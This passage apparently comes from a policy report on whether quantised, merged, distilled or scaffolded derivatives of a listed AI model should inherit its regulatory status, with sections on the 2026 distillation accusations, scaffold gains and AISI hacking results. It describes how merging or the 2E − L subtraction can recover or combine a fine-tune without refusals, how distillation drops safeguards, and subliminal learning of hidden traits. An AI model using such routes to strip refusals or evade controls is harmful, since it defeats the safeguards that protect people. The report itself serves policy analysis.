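How a law counts RL also affects who crosses the threshold. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token a model generates and learns from in RL, which is the six used in ordinary training plus two for generating the token. An outsider crosses the threshold for L after 12.5 trillion tokens of RL if a law counts all eight, or after about 17 trillion if it counts only the six that update the weights. Neither count includes the compute used by a separate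 model to grade the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a single total doesn't show how much compute went into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results.

### What compute misses in cases A, B and E

Compute limits how much new material B can have learned, because its maker had enough to train on only 1.7 billion tokens. But we can infer almost nothing from that budget about which of L's existing abilities B now uses, or whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K experiment involved about 90,000 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Repeating it on L would take at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so B's maker could do it three times within that budget.

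A, the quantised copy, was made without training. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantising changes almost every weight slightly, but the errors largely cancel out. If 4,096 errors of similar size have random signs, they typically add up to about 64 times one error (the square root of 4,096). Fine-tuning makes coordinated changes, and 4,096 changes of similar size in the same direction add up to about 4,096 times one change. B's weights can therefore be closer to L's than A's are, even though B behaves much less like L.

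A would normally keep L's abilities and refusals, although rounding could change borderline answers, especially at lower precision. Pruning is riskier because it removes parts of the model, and the fine-tuning that often follows could weaken the model's refusals further.

Merging is the hardest of the three for a compute rule to handle. E, the average of L and B, contains half of the change that fine-tuning made, but behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. E might refuse nearly everything that L refuses or almost none of it, and someone has to test it to find out.

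Even if E passes that test, anyone who also has L can recover B, apart from small rounding errors, by calculating 2E − L. Merging can also combine two fine-tunes of L, one with a specialist skill and one without refusals, into a model that may have both properties. Neither operation would count towards a threshold that measures only new training compute.

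## Does a distilled model take over what its teacher could do?

A distilled model usually takes over part of what its teacher could do. In published experiments, small student models have gained 20 to 50 points on tests of skills that their training text covered well, and almost nothing on other tests. The teacher's safeguards probably don't carry over, though the public evidence on that is thin. A student contains none of its teacher's weights, so a control list that covers only models derived from a listed model's weights would miss it, however capable it is.

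### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Applied to language models, it relies on the fact that a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A developer with full access to the teacher runs teacher and student on the same text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

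loss = −Σᵥ T(v) × ln S(v),

where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is 0.76, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.39 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student therefore learns that the answer is Canberra and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

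Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the teacher's written answers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Training treats each token the teacher wrote as the only right one, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 when the teacher writes "Canberra" and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 when it writes "Melbourne". If the teacher picks its words according to its probabilities, the average loss over many answers is again 0.76. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but with more noise, and the student needs more of it. Researchers call the detail missing from any one answer "dark knowledge", a term that appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

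A teacher's wording can also be hard for a student to learn from if it is too unlike the student's own. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping the training text close to the student's style. Other researchers have the student write its own attempts and use the teacher's help to score them. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained this way scored 59.8 on the researchers' test, compared with 55.4 when it only imitated responses written with the teacher's help.

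*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four other ways developers use strong models: writing training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning data from elsewhere, and grading another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A drafter would have to decide which of these make the model being trained a student. If L only graded another model's attempts, that model might never have trained on L's text, even though L's grades influenced what it learned.

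Case D, the student of L, starts from random weights, but many students start from an existing model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on answers from OpenAI's o1. The resulting model started with Qwen's weights and took only training data from o1. A list that extends to models built from a listed model's weights would cover it if Qwen were listed, but not if only o1 were.

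### What students acquire

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Meta model with 3 billion parameters on worked answers from three commercial models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%, so most of the gain came from the teachers' written reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on questions and final answers alone raised it to 11%. The low starting scores suggest that the original model often failed to answer in the expected form, so it may have learned format as well as mathematics.

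A stronger student gained more on hard problems. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using only text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 24% to 65%, and its scores on three other contests rose by 21 to 38 points. But it gained at most 1.6 points on tests of science, health questions and following instructions. The researchers ran the student with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so it may already have had some of the mathematical ability it showed after training.

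Distillation can also make up for a large difference in size. The best student in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 30.3% as a coding agent, while a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation scored 30.6%.

Some qualities pass more easily than others. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers taught a model with under a billion parameters to summarise text, and measured

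share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before).

The student closed 92% of the gap with its teacher in summary length but only 12% in faithfulness to the source. These ratios can mislead when teacher and student start close together, but the pattern is plausible because length is easier to copy than faithfulness.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. A student can also overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of that lead to Sonnet being distilled from Opus.

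### Whether refusals and safeguards carry over

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another company distils it. It also claims that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when its training text contains little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over to them. Anthropic attributes the second claim to its own research but gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

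The claim about safeguards is plausible because a student learns what its training text contains. Someone who collects Claude's answers to coding problems gets almost no refusals, and can delete any that appear. Anthropic's filters are software separate from its models, so a student cannot learn them from the text. But a distiller who included dangerous requests and the teacher's refusals could teach the student to refuse, and any developer can add its own safety training. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* is more cautious than Anthropic, noting only that distilled models may not keep the original's guardrails.

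If Anthropic's other claim is right, an inspector could not clear D by searching its training text for biology or hacking, so someone would have to test D itself.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits its training text never mentions. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats far more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and showed that it could also pass on harmful tendencies.

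The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that if two models begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the starting weights differ, training on the same outputs need not move the student towards the teacher.

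Later work suggests the effect is fragile, at least in models whose weights are public. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 number lists per experiment. The effect was weak when the rank (roughly the size) of the LoRA correction was too low or too high, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher biased toward wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without them. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. They also describe work by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who traced the effect to the few tokens where the biased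 teacher chose differently from an unbiased one. Leaving those tokens out of the training removed the effect.

These results don't fully settle the matter. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

Subliminal learning is a weak reason to list D. D starts from random weights and its maker trains all of them, so D lacks both conditions that favour the effect. A student that starts from L's own weights could be affected, but a rule based on descent would already cover that student. The finding matters more to a developer that distils one version of its own model into another.

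### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and faced American accusations that it had built the model by distilling leading US models. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had done so, but argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

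The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

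Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with public dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone for nearly three weeks from 12 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Lambert had written in August that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on K3.

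Anthropic published its own, larger figures the same month. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
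| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, cautions that Anthropic's earlier counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified.

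China responded to the advisory within two days. The Commerce Ministry called it groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry dismissed the claims as smears, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

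A November Reuters article, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Unlike the advisory, it describes specific projects that the researchers had written up themselves. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distil American models. Neither Alibaba nor the university replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

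### How much of those models' ability came from distillation?

Nobody outside the companies has measured this. CNAS, which supports strong action against distillation, explains that measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled text. Outsiders don't have the companies' starting models or data, and the two training runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

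The alleged quantities are large enough to matter. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that the February figures amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of R1. At Interconnects' assumed tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than the trillion that L generated for D. But volume is a crude guide, because the exchanges included engineering help and the companies may have discarded much of the text.

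Benchmark scores also don't settle whether a distilled model takes over its teacher's abilities. On Epoch AI's index of AI capability, the best Chinese models were about 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP points out that these scores can't be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. The gap also doesn't closely follow the alleged distillation campaigns, since it widened during 2025 while they were growing.

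Informed opinion is divided on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the Senate in April that distillation gives Chinese companies a clear boost but is unlikely to be the primary factor. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) considers its effect oversold.

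CNAS argues that technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps them, but it doesn't show that distillation is the core of what they do, since a shortcut that saved a few months would also be worth the money.

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important and is mainly useful early in post-training, when a million or so good examples can introduce a model to a new kind of problem. After that, a developer still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. This seems the most convincing account of the technical evidence, though Lambert builds open models and might be expected to favour it. If he is right, a student's abilities will depend less and less on which model was its teacher.

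### Should a student inherit its teacher's status?

The case for inheritance is that if a government lists L because L can find serious flaws in software, it should also care about any model that has learned the same skill from L. If distilled models were exempt, anyone could escape the list by distilling L.

Opponents reply that developers may train on L's outputs without knowing it, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by AI models. They add that students are often much weaker than their teachers, and that distillation is so common that the rule would cover a very large number of models.

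These arguments lead to different conclusions for different students. Suppose a second student is the same size as D and was trained on the same amount of text, but L and nine unrelated, unlisted models each wrote a tenth of its training text.

#### Capability

D has 1/125 as many parameters as L and almost certainly can't match L's general ability. It might come close in one skill if its maker devoted most of the trillion tokens to that skill. The case for listing D is therefore weak if L is listed for its general ability, and much stronger if L is listed for a single dangerous skill that can fit into a small model.

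The ten-teacher student could be as capable as D or more so. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five frontier models' predictions of what readers pay attention to and trained one 8-billion-parameter student on the result. The student kept 90% of the combined teachers' advantage over a simple baseline and scored statistically level with the best single frontier model. The task was narrow, but the result shows that a small student can draw on several teachers at once. It is hard to say that the ten-teacher student's ability came from L, though, because if the other nine teachers had the same skill, the student would probably have learned it without L.

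#### Evasion

At the price used earlier for American rules, $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the computing for D and its training text costs about $2 million, compared with $300 million for L. Buying the text commercially would cost more, for example $10 million for a trillion tokens at $10 per million. A company or government could easily afford either, so the concern about evasion is reasonable, although the evader gets D rather than L.

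A rule that covers only direct students is easy to avoid. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil that developer's models freely. A developer can also avoid a rule by adding teachers. The withdrawn US export control counted a closed teacher's training only if more than 10% of the student's training used that teacher's data. L generated exactly 10% of the text used to train the ten-teacher student, so L's training would not have counted.

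#### Model outputs on the web

This objection protects a developer who collected public web pages that happened to include some of L's answers, but not D's maker, who requested every token from L, or the maker of the ten-teacher student. The EU deals with such accidental collection by leaving public text out of the count. A list could instead require that the developer knew, or should have known, where the text came from.

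It can be hard to establish that a developer knew which model it was distilling, though. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer could claim not to know which model had produced them. If Moonshot did return Claude's answers under Kimi's name, a developer who trained on those answers would have been distilling Claude while believing the teacher was Kimi.

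#### Weaker students

Most students are probably weaker than their teachers, but the exceptions are important enough that a blanket exemption would be a mistake. Sonnet overtook Opus for a time, and a 9-billion-parameter student nearly matched a model about four times its size. Because gains vary so much between skills, a regulator can't tell from D's size or math scores whether it has the skill that put L on the list.

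#### The number of models

The objection about reach is the strongest of the three. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs. If GPT-4o were listed, the allegation were true and K2.5 retained what K2 had learned, then Inkling would also be listed under unlimited inheritance. So would Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, even if neither Cursor nor Thinking Machines had trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

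Limiting the rule to direct students with one dominant teacher, as the original RAISE Act roughly did, would keep the number of covered models manageable. The rule would cover D if it set no minimum cost, but it would not cover the student with ten teachers. That is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the ten-teacher student may be more capable than D.

A regulator therefore has better reason to test a student that learned from L than to list it automatically. It could reasonably require D's maker to show that D lacks the skill for which L is listed. If the ten-teacher student scored high, the regulator would know that the model is dangerous, but not that L made it so. The regulator could avoid arguing over L's role by listing the student on its own results.

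## Does adding tools and scaffolding make a different item?

Adding a scaffold changes the product but not the model. The weights in case F, the agent system that calls L, are L's, so L stays listed and the only question is whether the system around it is listed too. Case G contains no listed model, so it has no status to inherit, although its scaffold lets it match L on tests. How much this gap matters depends on how much ability a scaffold can add. For recent models, switching scaffolds often changes cost more than ability, while letting a model work for longer can add a great deal of ability.

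### What a scaffold does

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and the owner asks an agent built on L to fix the fault. L can only take in and produce text, so the scaffold has to do everything else.

The scaffold first sends L the request, a description of the available tools and an instruction to plan. L writes a plan to reproduce the double charge, find the code responsible, change it and test the change. L then outputs a request, in an agreed format, to search the shop's code for the word "charge". The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and sends the results to L as new text. L then outputs its next request.

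After a few hundred rounds, the record of the work is longer than L can read at once, so the scaffold has L summarise the older part and replaces it with the summary. The scaffold may also save notes to a file. The agent has no other memory, because L keeps nothing between requests.

If three pieces of code look suspicious, the scaffold can start three copies of L, which are separate conversations using the same weights, and get a fix from each. It then runs the shop's tests on all three fixes. If they all fail, it sends the error messages back to L and tries again until a fix passes or the budget runs out.

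Repeated attempts are most useful when a test can check them. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Without a test, the owner would have ten possible fixes and no good way to choose among them.

The job does not change L's weights. If the owner later fine-tunes L on the job's records, the result is a derived model like B, and any rule on added training applies to it.

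Scaffolds range from simple to elaborate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI agents, describes four. ReAct is a bare loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate them. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with longer instructions and a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helpers to search code or plan.

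### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare such improvements with extra training. If a model trained with compute C performs better with a scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need compute C′ to perform equally well, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

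Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 55% with a scaffold. If a model from the same family needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to solve 55% without the scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

One of their examples closely resembles case G. An agent design called LATS explores many possible solutions, tests them and uses the results to decide which to develop further. With LATS, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems when GPT-4 had only a few worked examples to follow. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

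Most of the techniques in the 2023 estimates had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. G was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and L with 3 × 10^26. If the two developers were equally efficient at training, G's scaffold would need a gain of about 60 to match L, which is towards the high end of those estimates. If G's developer were more efficient, the scaffold would need a smaller gain.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Each gain applies only to the task measured, whereas extra training tends to help with many tasks. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task, such as running laboratory equipment, at all without a scaffold.

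The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the study, asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on several tests, but the researchers found smaller gains on newer models. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools without being told how, so a scaffold now has to improve on a much stronger unaided model.

### What a different scaffold adds to recent models

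METR compared scaffolds by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to gauge the role of chance, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, which METR had not done with its scaffolds. But Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person to check in on the work, and nobody did so in METR's tests.

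Other comparisons found larger differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern but did not find it. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model he tested, and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace left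 the models' reasoning modes off, so the better scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally do themselves.

Scaffolds often affect cost more than accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three coding scaffolds on two models. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Using a public leaderboard that runs the same models in several scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one sometimes made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. On GAIA, though, the same switch helped some models and hurt others.

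These results make it hard to predict how a scaffold will affect a particular model's performance, but they suggest that a competent general scaffold now brings out most of a strong model's ability on ordinary coding tasks. A cheaper scaffold can still matter to a regulator worried about large numbers of attacks, since an attacker using it can afford to launch more.

### What more computation adds

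Researchers can also keep the scaffold fixed and let the model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token limit, summarised older text when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

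| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

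The gains in software were small partly because the starting token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was. This overstates how well the system would perform for a user who can't check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

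The largest gains are in hacking, where a model can usually check whether an attack worked. AISI measured how long a hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, models can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also built a simulated corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into fully. No model it tested did so with a limit below 30 million tokens.

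In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. AISI has acknowledged that it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but its comparisons suggest that some models are much better than others at using a large token budget.

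Scaffolding now adds less where developers have trained models to do what the scaffold used to do, such as planning and calling tools. It still adds a lot on long tasks where the agent can check its own work, including much of hacking, programming and mathematics. These are among the abilities for which a government might list a model.

### When the system contains L

The EU AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is an essential component of a system, but a system also needs other components, such as a user interface. By this definition, L is a model and F is a system.

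The line between model and system is less clear in other laws. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which defined a model only by its relation to a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A drafter could adopt these definitions fairly easily, and L's scaffold, tools and saved notes would then fall outside the model.

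Under EU law, the duties attached to L remain when L is built into F. The European Commission explains that a developer that builds its own model into its own product has the duties for models as well as any that apply to the system. If another company builds the product, the model's developer keeps the duties for the model, and the other company may have duties for the system. L's developer must therefore assess and reduce L's systemic risks even when L runs inside F. F's maker does not become the provider of a model with systemic risk just by connecting L to tools.

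A treaty could use the same rule, controlling L wherever it runs without listing F separately. If F came with a copy of L's weights, exporting F would also export L, so the existing control would apply. If F sent its requests to L over the internet, cutting off access to L would disable F or force its maker to use another model.

Listing all of F would have some benefits, because the scaffold might make L better at hacking than it was when the regulator tested it, or draw out behaviour that L's developer had tried to prevent. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because components they added had brought out the behaviour. The maker of a scaffold can therefore be held responsible for it even if the model inside belongs to someone else.

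But listing every system that contains L would also cover a tool that uses L only to translate menus. SB 1047's clause on copies "combined with other software" was similarly broad. An exemption based on L's share of the product's value would be as easy to manipulate as the *de minimis* rule for American parts.

It would be better to test L with strong scaffolds before deciding what controls it needs. The EU's Code of Practice already expects this of companies that sign its safety chapter. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, these companies must bring out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do. These methods include better scaffolds, more tools and more computation. The institute reviewed one model from each of eight companies and found such methods reported for the models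 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not for the other five.

No test can include scaffolds that people have yet to invent. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying safeguards while a model is still somewhat below the level considered dangerous. A treaty could also require F's maker to report to the regulator if F did much better than L had done in its official tests. This would not require listing F.

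### When the system does not contain L

AISI's hacking results include something close to case G. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably do tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do tasks that take about 4 hours, twice as long as the strongest models managed with 2.5 million. But the strongest models reached 14 hours when they also had 50 million tokens. A weaker model with a good scaffold may therefore match L's test results from last year, but not what L can do with the same scaffold.

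G's developer never used L, so none of the rules on descent, added training or components cover G. Only a capability criterion could cover it, either in the definition of a listed item or as grounds for adding G to the list by name.

Training compute would not identify G either, because its 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Run-time computation doesn't appear to count, because the Act's cumulative total concerns computation used to improve a model before deployment. Even a long task uses comparatively little. If G has 10^11 parameters and processes 50 million tokens on a task, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the task takes about 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of G's training compute.

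The EU could still cover G's model, because the European Commission can designate individual models. In its FAQ on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The guidelines also advise developers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

Designation still applies to the model rather than the system that performed well. Suppose a company downloads an ordinary open model and builds an unusually good hacking agent around it. The Commission could designate the model, but the duties would fall on its developer, who may have had nothing to do with the agent. The same model might also be used in thousands of harmless products. A treaty meant to cover G should allow the regulator to list the system and place the duties on whoever built it.

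The regulator would have to specify the scaffold and token budget used in the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores on this coding benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. If a treaty had listed every model above a fixed score on the benchmark, some models might have become listed because of the upgrade, although nobody had changed them.

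### Routers, remote access and scaffolds sold alone

A router is software that sends each request to one of several models, usually to save money. Suppose a company sells a router that chooses among ten models, and only L is listed. Under a strict component rule, the whole product would be listed, so customers would need permission to use the other nine models through the router even though they could use them freely elsewhere.

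An exemption based on the share of requests would be worse. The router might send only 2% of requests to L, but if L is the strongest and most expensive model, these are likely to be the hardest 2%. It makes more sense to apply the controls to each request that reaches L. The company would have to record which model handled each request and block L for customers who aren't allowed to use it. If L planned a task and the other nine models carried it out, the whole task should count as a use of L.

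The drug treaties' test of recoverability can help with the router. If customers can choose L or word their requests so that the router reliably picks it, the company is in effect supplying L. If they can reach L only for a narrow job and can't redirect it, there is much less reason for control. If the nine unlisted models together can match L, removing L from the router leaves another version of case G.

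If F's maker uses L through a programming interface, it never has L's weights, so a control on transferring weights would not affect F. The EU avoids this gap by treating such access as one way of placing a model on the market. A treaty could similarly treat remote use of L as supplying it.

The rule would also have to deal with intermediaries. If F's maker is in a country where anyone may use L but sells F in a country where L is restricted, L's developer may see only requests from F's maker. The maker should then be responsible for checking its customers, at least if F gives them general use of L. L's developer is still well placed to enforce the rule because it can suspend the maker's account.

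A scaffold sold without a model contains no weights, so it inherits nothing from L. It can't do anything without a model, so a regulator can test it only by choosing a model to run in it. If the buyer connects the scaffold to L through their own account, the buyer has made F, and the seller may not know.

Scaffolds can still be valuable enough to steal. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026, and argue that the harm from such a leak depends on how closely the scaffold and model fit together. They suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which would make the scaffold less useful to anyone without Claude. A leak would do more harm if the scaffold substantially improved any model.

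Listing general-purpose scaffolds would achieve little. METR's bare loop did about as well as Claude Code when both used Opus 4.5, and a competent programmer or an AI model can write such a loop quickly. A few scaffolds might deserve an entry because of the tools they include, such as a library of unpublished software flaws or instructions for running a laboratory that makes dangerous chemicals. The entry should describe those tools, which would be dangerous whether or not the model using them was listed.

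## Can the weights show that one model descends from another?

Someone who has both models' weights can usually tell whether they share an ancestor, even after long retraining, pruning or merging. The best of these "white-box" tests, which read the weights, made no errors on the public models their developers tried, but those trials were too small to show how often such a test would wrongly identify two models as related. Telling which of two related models came first is harder.

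### Why descent leaves a trace

Before pre-training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Training then adjusts them, but a huge number of different settings would work about equally well, and the random start largely determines which of these the model ends up near. Two developers who train the same architecture on the same text from different random starts therefore get models that behave alike but have almost unrelated weights. Fine-tuning starts from already trained weights and usually changes them only slightly.

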